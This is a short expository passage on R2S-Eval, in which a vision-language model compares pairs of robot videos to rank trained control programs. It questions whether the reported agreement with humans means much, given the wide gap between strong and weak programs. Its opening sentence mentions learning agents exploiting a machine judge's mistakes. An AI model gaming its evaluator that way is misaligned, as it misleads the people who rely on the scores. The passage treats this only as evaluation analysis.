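Ranking robots that have finished training is easier for a machine than producing training labels, because no agent learns to exploit its mistakes. In *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model describes the robot's smoothness, progress and handling of objects in each of two videos, then compares the descriptions to pick a winner. The order of the videos is random, and ties are not allowed. *R2S-Eval* reports that the model's choices agree with human preferences. But three of the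 six control programs it ranked succeeded in 54% to 66% of real attempts and the other three in 2% to 7%, so much of the ranking would have been obvious to almost any judge.
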